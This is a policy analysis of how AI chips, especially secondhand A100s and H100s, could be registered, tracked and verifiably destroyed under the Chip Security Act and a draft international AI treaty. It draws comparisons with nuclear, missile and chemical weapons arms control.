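In a network check, a server at a known location sends the chip a signal, and the chip returns a reply that proves its identity. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's signal must be less than 1,000 kilometers away. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites estimates that the software update might cost less than a million dollars and that the system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, a small fraction of the chips' value.

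Whether the method works at scale is still in dispute. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster's account is easy to believe because researchers have already demonstrated the method on H100s.

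Even a reliable network check would help a treaty registry only a little. A check that locates a chip to within 1,000 kilometers can show that a chip in Malaysia has not moved to China, but it cannot distinguish a declared data center from a hidden one in the next town or detect a sale to a nearby buyer. It also requires the chip to prove its identity, which almost no A100 can do. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require hardware changes, so exporters of A100s would have to rely on audits or company statements.

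*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be unannounced, so an owner might have time to prepare. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the Supermicro indictment describes this sort of preparation, with replica servers set out before an inspection.

The Act would reach some chips that Nvidia has already sold, because its main requirement applies whenever someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. An A100 in Singapore would therefore come under the rules when its owner next sold it, but not while the owner kept it there. Huizenga's text also lets Commerce check the ownership and location of exported chips, and keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. That record is the closest the bill comes to a chip registry, but Commerce would not have to create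 it.

The system would not cover chips inside the United States, because the bill expressly does not direct Commerce to apply the requirements there. It would also leave out V100s, since the bill mainly uses the existing export categories. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would require about $12 million in spending from 2026 to 2031, which suggests a modest program rather than a worldwide census.

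### Article V of the draft agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has much stricter rules, mostly in Article V. An international inspectorate called the Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the work.

| Paragraph | What governments would have to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep every covered chip cluster in a declared facility that inspectors can visit, for instance within 12 hours of reaching an international airport |
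| 2 | Leave smaller holdings alone, but make reasonable efforts to notice when sales create a new cluster |
| 3 | Find, list and consolidate all covered clusters within 120 days, without splitting or hiding any |
| 4 | Let other countries observe the process, and supply chain-of-custody records for transfers if asked |
| 5 | Submit a register within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days |
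| 6 | Give 14 days' notice before a transfer, wait for approval and let inspectors watch |
| 7 | Count broken and surplus chips as working until the inspectorate has certified their destruction |

The register would list the location, type and number of chips in each cluster, the equipment connecting them, and serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available". Under that qualifier, an owner of old chips could list 500 A100s by the serial numbers on their boards and omit the numbers fused into the processors. An inspector would then have no way to tell whether a processor had been moved to another board.

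The 90-day interval between updates works better for keeping records than for detecting theft. Under the draft's assumptions about chip speed, about 130 H100s could exceed 10^24 FLOP in that time. At 35 percent utilization, it would take about 1,200 A100s. Inspectors would need cameras, seals or surprise visits to notice losses of that size in time, and Article VII of the draft provides for continuous monitoring at declared sites.

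Two of the draft's timetables seem to conflict. Article V allows 120 days to find every covered cluster, while an appendix allows two years for those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. Under the appendix, owners are also expected to have reported all covered clusters by day 100. The most likely reading is that owners must declare their clusters within four months and governments will spend the rest of the two years looking for undeclared ones. Many of the clusters found late would belong to brokers and small resellers, since satellite images and electricity bills do not reveal unplugged servers.

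The draft treaty's rules on transfers are stricter than the commentary that accompanies them. Paragraph 6 requires notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, with no minimum number, and Article VI requires inspectors to authorize and track every sale. Taken literally, these rules would require a student to get international approval to sell one used A100. The commentary describes a looser system in which governments try to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent and do not register single chips. Negotiators would have to choose between the two, and this is one of the treaty's most important choices for secondhand chips.

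Article VI would set a presumption of approval for sales between member countries and a presumption of denial for sales to other countries. But the United States and China could each veto the inspectorate's decisions, so in a period of tension either government could hold up the other's resale trade.

### Dead chips that still count

Under Paragraph 7, a chip would stay on the register until inspectors had overseen its destruction and issued a certificate. An owner could not remove it just by claiming that it had failed or gone to a recycler, and could not salvage or resell any of its components without permission.

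A rule of this kind is needed because a chip its owner considers dead may be repairable. One Shenzhen workshop claims to fix up to 500 a month. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and have them destroyed, so that nobody repairs them for an unmonitored site. Governments would have to offer a price that competes with what a workshop would pay. A working A100 sells for $10,000 in China and a repair costs up to $2,800, so a broken one could fetch several thousand dollars there.

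The workload looks manageable. If chips everywhere failed permanently at the rates implied by replacements on Delta, the Illinois supercomputer (0.36 to 0.82 percent a year), a world stock of 20 million would lose 72,000 to 164,000 chips a year, or a few hundred a day. Retirements would add far more in the peak years, but they would come in large lots at predictable times.

Warranty returns would cause more trouble. A customer who sends a faulty H100 back to Nvidia would be transferring an AI chip under the draft, so the government would have to give 14 days' notice and the inspectorate would have to approve. The only exception is for safety or security emergencies. Nvidia would also need permission to reuse parts from the returned chip. A standing approval for named repair centers, with an exact count of chips entering and leaving, would solve most of these problems.

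The draft leaves the approved methods of destruction to an annex that does not exist yet. Crushing a board might leave the processor intact, and someone could then mount it on another board. The annex would have to specify how the silicon itself must be destroyed and how inspectors would match the fragments to an entry in the register.

### The 16-H100 limit applied to old chips

The threshold for a covered cluster uses the same TPP measure as American export law. The limit for an undeclared holding is a TPP of 253,184, the combined total of 16 H100s. An owner could keep 50 A100s under the TPP limit alone (50 × 4,992 = 249,600), but the memory limit of 1,280 GB reduces that to 16 if they are the 80 GB model.

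The next table gives the largest holding within both limits. Its last column assumes 16-bit arithmetic and 35 percent utilization, or 30 percent for V100s.

| Chip | Allowed by speed | Allowed by memory | Allowed by both | Years for that holding to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16 GB | 126 | 80 | 80 | 11 |
| V100, 32 GB | 126 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| A100, 40 GB | 50 | 32 | 32 | 9 |
| A100, 80 GB | 50 | 16 | 16 | 18 |
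| H100, 80 GB | 16 | 16 | 16 | 6 |
| H200, 141 GB | 16 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| B200, 180 GB | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

For every old chip in the table, memory is the tighter limit. Without the memory limit, 50 A100s would be allowed, and they would reach the ceiling in under six years, about as fast as 16 H100s. The memory rule therefore makes the threshold safer for old hardware than a rule based on speed would. Oddly, it also lets an owner keep 32 A100s with 40 GB of memory but only 16 with 80 GB, even though the 32 cards can do twice the arithmetic.

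No single holding in the table is much of a threat, but someone might combine several. Finishing a training run in a year would take 10 undeclared holdings of 40 GB A100s or 19 of the 80 GB model. Holdings that work on the same job form one cluster, so combining them would clearly violate the draft, but inspectors would still have to discover that 10 apparently unrelated owners were cooperating.

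Scher and colleagues mention lowering the threshold to eight H100-equivalents as a possible revision. This would double the number of separate holdings a cheater needed. It would also lower the memory limit to 640 GB, so a single server of eight H200s, which need not be declared under the present draft, would become a covered cluster. A minimum count of chips at one address might work better for old hardware, but no draft appears to include one.

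### Other designs for a registry

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a system in which chips would be removed from the count at elimination facilities, which inspectors would monitor along with data centers and storage sites. Fixed facilities would be easier to monitor than a shredding truck that visits a different customer every day, but working chips would have to be moved to them, and a state might divert some on the way. The draft treaty requires oversight of destruction but does not specify where it should happen, so Baker's facilities could fill that gap.

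Scher and Thiergart's 2024 survey of verification mechanisms describes a set of overlapping checks more than a registry. Several of these, including satellite imaging and electricity monitoring, cannot find retired chips in a warehouse until someone switches them on.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) is mainly about checking what chips have been used for. Software on each chip would occasionally save a record of the model held in its memory, and developers would keep enough information to prove how they had trained that model. Inspectors would then examine a sample of chips. Shavit also proposes monitoring the supply chain so that nobody can evade inspection by collecting chips that the inspectors don't know about.

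Sampling works well against large violations but poorly against slow ones that use few chips. Even if inspectors had a perfect list of all 1.76 million A100s and A800s, and one record was enough to expose a forbidden run, they would have to examine about 400 chips to have a 90 percent chance of catching a cheat who was using 10,000. If the cheat was using 290, they would have to examine about 14,000. In practice, the cheat would try to use chips missing from the list, which sampling from the list would not find. The A100 also has weaker means of proving its identity than newer chips, so an owner could more easily tamper with the records.

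A lifecycle registry, such as the one in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, would track each chip from the factory to its destruction, regardless of how many chips its owner has. A chip's disappearance would itself be a violation. Of these designs, only this one keeps the record intact by default when a chip is resold. Under Article V, as the commentary explains it, a chip can drop out of the register simply because it moves to an owner with few others.

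The advantage is largest for chips not yet made. For an A100 that changed hands three times before the treaty, every design depends on the current owner declaring it or someone else finding it.

### Would there be few loose chips?

Scher and colleagues decided against registering every chip because they did not expect many "loose" H100-equivalents to remain unaccounted for once governments had catalogued the clusters, and because they expected whistleblowers and other methods to help detect new clusters. Their schedule gives "Never" as the date for registering a single H100-equivalent.

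This expectation is reasonable for the first months of an agreement. Most AI compute belongs to a few large companies, and in 2026 those companies are keeping even their oldest A100s in service. There is less evidence about smaller owners. The timelines in the appendix assume that cluster sizes follow a curve fitted to data on known AI supercomputers. Those data provide little evidence about how many chips are in eight-chip servers at universities, repair shops and brokers.

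The expectation becomes weaker over time because a catalogue lists the chips held at one point, and resale keeps moving them to new owners. On the sales model's slow schedule, owners will resell about 720,000 H100-equivalents of Hopper chips between 2028 and 2031. If 1 percent went to buyers below the cluster limit, 7,200 H100-equivalents would become loose. At 35 percent utilization, 92 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in a year, so the loose stock would be nearly 80 times what one covert run requires, or nearly 400 times if 5 percent went to such buyers.

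Older chips would also be easier to buy without attracting attention. The commentary recommends that governments monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, but three A100s total only 0.95. A buyer could collect 290 A100s in 97 purchases of three or fewer without exceeding that threshold in any purchase. With V100s, the buyer could buy seven at a time.

There are good arguments that secondhand chips would be hard to gather in large numbers. Paragraph 6 would require governments to report sales out of declared facilities in advance, so inspectors could limit how many chips reached small owners. *The Closing Window* recommends the same policy. A program that needed hundreds of chips would also have to deal with dozens of strangers, any of whom might be an undercover investigator or report an unusual buyer. And if the treaty froze chip progress, large owners would have less reason to sell, because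 they would have no better chips to replace their Hoppers.

These arguments are a better case for strictly controlling chips that leave declared sites than for having no register of individual chips. Inspectors who have approved a sale already have the chip's identity and the buyer's name. Keeping that entry open and requiring the buyer to report the next sale would take little more effort than closing it. Chips that were never at declared sites could stay off the register until their owners sold or repaired them, so the register would grow with the resale market.

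### What a full registry would cost

A registry of 20 million chips would be small compared with existing registries. American states keep records on more than 280 million vehicles and update them when a car is sold. If owners resell 100,000 Hoppers in 2028, mostly in servers of eight, and each server goes through three transactions, the inspectorate would handle about 37,500 notices that year, or about 100 a day. Under the fast schedule, it would handle about 500 a day.

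Delay would cost more than paperwork. Three transactions with 14 days' notice each would add up to six weeks of waiting. If an H100's value falls by 18 percent a year, as A100 rents have, the wait would take about $400 off a $20,000 chip. If the chip also sat idle, its owner would lose about $2,300 in rental income after running costs. Owners could avoid most of that loss by giving notice while the chip was still in use, but a refurbisher who has already unplugged it could not. A shorter notice period for sales between registered dealers would help, but it would give inspectors less time to arrange a visit.

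A $50 fee or technician's visit would hardly affect the sale of an H100, but it would add 50% to the price of a $100 V100 module. Some owners of cheap chips would throw them away, and others would sell them without reporting the sale. Many small violations would also make a registry less useful to inspectors, who could not easily tell a careless hobbyist from someone supplying a covert program.

Some owners might also have to give up physical possession of their chips. Under the draft, governments are expected to move many clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents into larger, monitored facilities, where the owners could use them remotely. Scher and colleagues compare this to renting from the cloud and do not consider it an excessive burden, but a hospital or law firm that bought its own server to keep confidential data in the building might disagree. Scher and colleagues also note that American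 authorities could take property for this purpose if they compensated the owners, as the Fifth Amendment requires.

Governments will have a more serious objection to sharing the register, which is that a rival could use a list of every large cluster and its location to find a country's computing power. The draft treats this as partly an advantage, describing consolidated chips as easier to "surveil and disable if necessary". Military and intelligence agencies would be especially reluctant, and the draft offers them more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. A government could partly address the problem by giving other countries an encrypted copy of the register and revealing only the entries inspectors choose to check. That would commit it to its declaration without exposing the whole list.

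Private owners have reasons for secrecy too. A server of eight used H100s is worth $150,000 or more, so a leaked address list would help thieves. Companies also consider the size of their clusters a commercial secret. Registering only the chip, its custodian and the country would reduce the harm from a leak, but an inspector looking for undeclared chips needs the address.

The salvage ban would conflict with European waste law, which ranks reuse above recycling. The repair trade and university laboratories also depend on old parts. If owners had to destroy every surplus chip whose transfer was refused, they would lose hardware that could have run medical or climate models for years. Licensed repair shops that recorded each part's serial number could preserve some of that reuse.

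A registry could exempt most small users by leaving out V100s and starting with the A100, as American export controls do. But a buyer could then get more than 10^24 FLOP in a year from about 850 unregistered V100s. At $100 each, the modules would cost $85,000, if the buyer could find that many at that price.

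## Arms control experience with inventories and verified destruction

Governments have opened inventories of nuclear material to outside inspectors since the 1960s and destroyed missiles in front of rival countries' inspectors since 1988. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds that the strongest of these inspection systems have had no known major failures. Weaker early versions repeatedly missed secret nuclear sites because their designers had concentrated on declared sites. Inspectors under missile and chemical weapons treaties were likewise good at checking what a government declared but much worse at finding what it had left out.

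### Balancing the books on nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to detect any diversion of material to weapons. Operators keep accounts for each site and regularly take stock. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* gives the balance that closes each accounting period:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments and other removals − closing inventory

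The first three terms give the amount that should be there according to the records, and the last is the amount the operator finds. At a plant that handles powders or liquids, a small difference is normal because measurements are imprecise. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 percent at a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel. If such a plant handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium, the uncertainty would be 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. For countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero.

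Chips can be counted too. Suppose a country starts the year with 500,000 registered A100s, receives 20,000, ships 12,000 abroad and destroys 8,000. It should end the year with 500,000. If a stocktake finds 495,000, then 5,000 chips, or 1 percent, are unaccounted for. An error of that size would be unremarkable at a plutonium plant but a serious failure in a chip registry, because 5,000 A100s equal about 1,600 H100s, roughly 100 times the draft treaty's limit for an undeclared cluster. At 35 percent utilization, they could pass 10^24 FLOP in three weeks.

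A registry would also show which 5,000 chips were missing and who last held each one, whereas inspectors looking for missing plutonium powder know only the missing weight. Many of the missing entries might turn out to be typing errors or unreported repairs.

However, a balance of zero does not prove honesty. If the same country reported destroying 8,000 chips but shredded only 3,000 and sent the other 5,000 to a hidden site, the stocktake would still find the expected 500,000. The IAEA lists overstated shipments and discards among the usual ways to hide a diversion, along with dummy items and material borrowed from another site during an inspection. Borrowing would be easy with chips, since one truck can carry several hundred. Inspectors could counter it by visiting several sites on the same day or by reading each chip's identity. The IAEA also matches every reported shipment with a receipt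 at the other end, and a registry could do the same for resales at little cost.

How often inspectors need to count depends on how quickly someone could misuse what is missing. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium metal into weapon parts takes 7 to 10 days, while doing the same with low-enriched uranium takes 3 to 12 months. For chips, the time depends on how many are missing. A yearly count might catch the loss of 290 A100s before they finished a forbidden training run, but it would probably come too late for 5,000.

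### When waste stops counting

Nuclear operators can remove waste from their inventory as a "measured discard" if they have measured it and disposed of it in a way that makes it unsuitable for further nuclear use. Stored waste that is currently unrecoverable also leaves the inventory but remains subject to inspection. Inspection ends only when the IAEA itself determines that the material has been used up, diluted beyond use or become "practicably irrecoverable".

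The IAEA made this test more specific in 1994. According to *Termination of international safeguards on nuclear material discards*, waste must meet criteria for its type, treatment and concentration of nuclear material, and the IAEA asks the country storing it to report later movements. In *Concentration Criteria for the Termination of International Safeguards on Nuclear Material Discards*, Moran proposed comparing the effort needed to recover a bomb's worth of material from waste with that needed to produce it from ordinary source material. Moran estimated that recovery would have to take about ten times as much effort to deter anyone from trying.

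Broken chips could have a similar intermediate status. The draft treaty would count them as working until inspectors certified their destruction, which would overstate a country's computing power. Listing them separately and keeping them under seal would make the count more accurate, and they would remain subject to inspection. Moran's comparison also gives a useful test of destruction. An A100 with a crushed board but an intact processor would fail it, because moving the processor to another board could cost less than buying another A100.

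### South Africa's first declaration

An accounting system needs a reliable starting figure. South Africa had been enriching uranium for well over a decade when it agreed to full inspections in September 1991. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how a team tried to verify that the country's first declaration was complete.

The team calculated how much uranium-235, the isotope needed for weapons, should have entered and left each enrichment plant. It then compared the accounts with operating logs, including electricity consumption from 1980 onward, and analyzed samples of the uranium. The logs of the plant that had made highly enriched uranium were consistent with its declared output, but the uranium-235 balance showed an "apparent discrepancy" at both enrichment plants. The IAEA thought poor measurement might explain it. Managers at the older plant had measured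 the enriched product carefully but had no formal program for checking measurements of the leftover depleted uranium, because it was worth little. South Africa also withheld shipping documents for some imports to protect its suppliers. The team concluded that it had found no evidence of an incomplete inventory, which is weaker than concluding that the inventory was complete.

Six months later, in March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before the inspectors arrived. The uranium from the weapons was already in the declared stock, so the disclosure did not contradict the inspectors' count. A chip inventory could likewise be correct without showing that the owner had once used the chips for a forbidden training run.

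Inspectors would face similar gaps in the records of old chips. Owners have little reason to keep careful accounts of V100 modules worth $100 each, just as South Africa's managers neglected depleted uranium. Electricity bills and cloud billing records could help show whether a declared fleet was plausible, but they may not survive. South Africa's agreement required it to keep records for only five years, and the team was fortunate that many went back to the mid-1970s. American exporters must also keep export records for five years, so those for A100s shipped in 2020 may already be gone. Governments could order chip sellers to preserve their records now, long before anyone agrees on a treaty.

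### Cutting up missiles and bombers

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. They had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* specified how to destroy each model. Just before destruction began, an inspector from the other side recorded the type and number of items. If the owner chose to burn a missile stage, an inspector had to watch it continuously from the final check until the fire ended. Both sides then confirmed the result in writing.

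START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, had similar rules. Under its *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items*, inspectors read a mobile missile's unique identifier before the missile was destroyed. Both protocols required many of the cuts to be made away from assembly joints, so that nobody could bolt the pieces back together.

| Treaty and item | What the owner had to do | How the other side checked |
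|---|---|---|
| INF, SS-20 missile | Blow up the missile or burn its stages, and crush the front section | Inspectors on site |
| START I, missile for a mobile launcher | Burn or blow up any remaining solid fuel, then crush, cut or blow up the motor cases | Inspectors on site, after reading the identifier |
| START I, missile silo | Dig out to 8 meters or blast to 6 meters | Satellites, with the hole left open for 90 days |
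| START I, heavy bomber | Cut off the tail, remove the wings and cut the fuselage in two | Satellites for 90 days, or an inspection |
| New START, heavy bomber | Cut off a wing or the tail, or cut the fuselage in two | Satellites for 60 days |

The treaties' destruction procedures suited large objects. Owners could remove nuclear warheads and guidance equipment from missiles, and engines from bombers, before destroying the rest, because the treaties limited missiles and aircraft, which are hard to rebuild and easy to see. In an AI server, the important parts are the accelerators, each small enough to hold in one hand. A rule that required owners to cut the server's case in half could leave eight of them usable.

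New START took effect in 2011, and the parties later extended it to February 2026. It simplified the destruction of bombers but required detailed records. Each missile and bomber had its own identifier. The two sides exchanged a full set of data every six months and had to report most changes within five days, while the draft AI treaty would allow up to 90 days between updates. New START also had far fewer objects to track. It limited each side to 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, so the two countries together could have at most 1,600, fewer than the number of chips in many data centers.

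### The missiles that changed hands before the treaty

In October 1989 the Soviet Union declared that it had finished destroying its SS-23s, one of the missiles banned by the INF Treaty. The following March, East Germany announced that it was destroying some of its own, according to *The SS-23 Issue* (1990) by the American congressman Henry Hyde. East Germany had 24, and the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that if missiles just discovered in Czechoslovakia were also SS-23s, which was then uncertain, the two countries together would have 96, or about 30 percent of known Soviet production.

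The Soviet Union argued that it had broken no rule because it had transferred the SS-23 missiles before signing the treaty and the recipients were not parties to it. American officials accused it of bad faith. The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) reports that Bulgaria and Slovakia still had some of the missiles ten years after the treaty.

The SS-23 case is the closest precedent for chips sold before a registry exists. Inspectors watching the destruction of the declared missiles could not have discovered those already transferred. Similarly, a company could truthfully say that it had declared every A100 it owned, even if it had sold thousands the year before to a buyer in a country outside the agreement. An agreement could reduce this problem by requiring each government to disclose its current holdings and its transfers from the several years before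 signature.

### Chemical weapons and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most demanding rules for observing the destruction of weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) stay at a destruction plant while it operates and can monitor it with their own instruments. Governments must convert the chemicals in an "essentially irreversible" way and make the munitions permanently unusable. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of about 72,000 tonnes that member countries had declared.

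Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By early 2016 the OPCW had confirmed that all of it had been destroyed. But the declaration was incomplete. Inspectors found traces of nerve agents or their ingredients that Syria could not explain, and Syria amended its declaration many times. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible for an attack with the nerve agent sarin in April 2017, more than a year after the declared stock was gone. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 additional sites might have been involved in the program.

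Continuous inspection gave strong assurance about the 1,300 tonnes but almost none about the rest. Laboratory samples revealed much of the problem, but inspectors looking for chips would have no equivalent, because 300 A100s leave no chemical residue in the room that held them.

### How chips differ from weapons

Chips are much harder to find than missiles or nuclear material. They are small, and a stored chip emits no radiation and uses no power. Nvidia has sold about 1.76 million A100s and A800s, roughly 650 for every missile destroyed under the INF Treaty. Private companies own most of these chips. That does not rule out inspection, since the IAEA and the OPCW both visit private plants, but chips can be resold through online marketplaces, which is rare for reactors and chemical plants.

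In other ways, chips are easier to track. Each one carries its fused number, and a country can't secretly produce more A100s the way it might enrich more uranium. Because so few factories can make such chips, inspectors could watch production closely. Under the missile treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union sent teams of 30 monitors to live beside missile assembly plants in each other's territory and check everything leaving that was large enough to contain a banned missile. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* counts three plants monitored this way. Similar teams at chip factories could give a registry an exact starting count of new chips, although they would come too late for A100s, which left the factory long ago.

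### Rebuilding the opening inventory

For old chips, the opening inventory would be the least reliable part of the balance. Every later calculation starts from it, so a chip its owner never declares would never appear as missing.

Sales estimates are too rough to expose a false declaration. The estimate of 1.76 million A100s and A800s sold could be wrong by several hundred thousand, so the world's governments could together omit 200,000 chips and still declare a believable total.

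Nvidia's records would be far better, because it assigned the numbers fused into the chips. A complete list of those numbers, with each chip's first buyer, would turn the opening inventory into a list of chips to find. Nvidia's processor manufacturer could provide a separate count, and server makers could show which boards went into which machines. Two sets of records from companies in different countries would be harder to falsify than one.

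Suppose the list had 1.76 million numbers and owners declared 1.5 million chips, leaving 260,000 undeclared. At the permanent failure rates seen on Delta, the Illinois supercomputer, 35,000 to 70,000 chips would have failed in service over five years, which leaves about 200,000 unexplained. Brokers and recyclers could account for some of them, but many recyclers recorded only the weight of what they shredded.

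Scher and colleagues expect voluntary declarations to fall short because the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips. They would add mandatory reporting, supply-chain tracing, surprise inspections and rewards or protection for whistleblowers.

A buy-back could also help. If governments paid $8,000 for each working 80 GB A100, collecting 100,000 would cost $800 million. They would have to pay more in China, where used A100s are scarcer. The buyer should test each chip and match its fused number to Nvidia's list, or traders would hand in fakes. The American offer to help destroy the leftover SS-23s is a loose precedent. A covert program would not sell its chips, but a buy-back would remove honest and careless owners from the list of owners, so investigators could concentrate on the remaining names.

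About 290 A100s, less than 0.02 percent of those sold, could carry out a forbidden training run in a year. No plausible search would leave so few unaccounted for. A registry of old chips would make large diversions hard to hide, but without help from intelligence agencies and informants, it could not rule out a small diversion for a slow training run.

### Checking a scrapped lot by sampling

When an owner delivers chips for destruction, inspectors need to know that they are the registered chips and not substitutes. They don't have to test every one. If inspectors choose chips at random from a large lot, the chance that they miss every substitute is:

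chance of missing all substitutes = (1 − share of substitutes)^(number checked)

If 2 percent of the chips are substitutes, each check has a 98 percent chance of finding a genuine one. The chance that 149 checks find only genuine chips is 0.98^149, or just under 5 percent, so inspectors have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one substitute.

| Share of substitutes | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
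|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A clean sample does not prove that the whole lot is genuine. If 100 chips in a lot of 10,000 were substitutes, inspectors who checked 149 would miss them all about 22 percent of the time.

Inspectors may do better to set the sample size by the number of chips a cheat needs. If they check 1 percent of all A100s sent for destruction, they have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of 290 substitutes, even if the owner spreads them over many lots. For 500,000 chips, that would mean 5,000 checks.

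The calculation assumes that inspectors choose the chips themselves and can always recognize a substitute. If they recognize one only half the time, they need about twice as many checks. They also have to spread the sample widely. For the 2 percent case, they should test one chip in each of 149 servers. If the owner replaced the chips a whole server at a time, inspecting all 152 accelerators in 19 eight-chip servers would find a replacement only 32 percent of the time.

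Dead chips are the hardest to check, because inspectors can't switch them on to read the ID numbers fused into them. An X-ray would reveal an empty replica, but it might not distinguish an H100 from an A100, since their processors are almost the same size. An owner could submit cheap, dead A100s as broken H100s and keep the H100s. To catch this, inspectors would have to open some of the packages and examine the processors under a microscope.

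### What destruction has to achieve

Destruction should make both the processor and the memory unusable. The processor matters most, but a country short of advanced memory might try to salvage the memory too. The P100, V100, A100, H100 and B200 each hold both in one sealed package, so one machine can destroy them together.

The equivalent of the missile treaties' rule about assembly joints is that the cut has to go through the silicon. A cut through the circuit board or between the board and the package would be useless, because workshops already separate those parts. An A100's processor is about 3 centimeters across and its memory stacks are about 1 centimeter, so a coarse shredder could let a memory stack through whole. Grinding everything into pieces a few millimeters across would remove that risk. The US National Security Agency already sets a 2-millimeter limit on the size of the pieces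 when solid-state drives that held classified data are destroyed.

After grinding, nobody can match a fragment to a particular chip. Inspectors would have to establish identity first and then make sure that nobody swapped the chips on the way to the machine. A workable procedure might be:

1. Inspectors choose a random sample, read the fused numbers on their own computer and compare them with the registry.
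2. They count the whole lot and keep it in sight or under seal until it enters the grinder, as INF inspectors did with missile stages awaiting burning.
3. They weigh the material before and after, pass the fragments through a sieve, and examine some under a microscope for intact silicon.
4. Both sides sign a report that lists every chip, and only then does the registry close the entries.

Displaying destroyed chips for satellites, as the bomber rules required for aircraft, would be pointless. Inspectors could instead keep a sealed sample of the fragments for 60 or 90 days, in case another government wanted to test it. The owner could sell the rest for its gold and copper.
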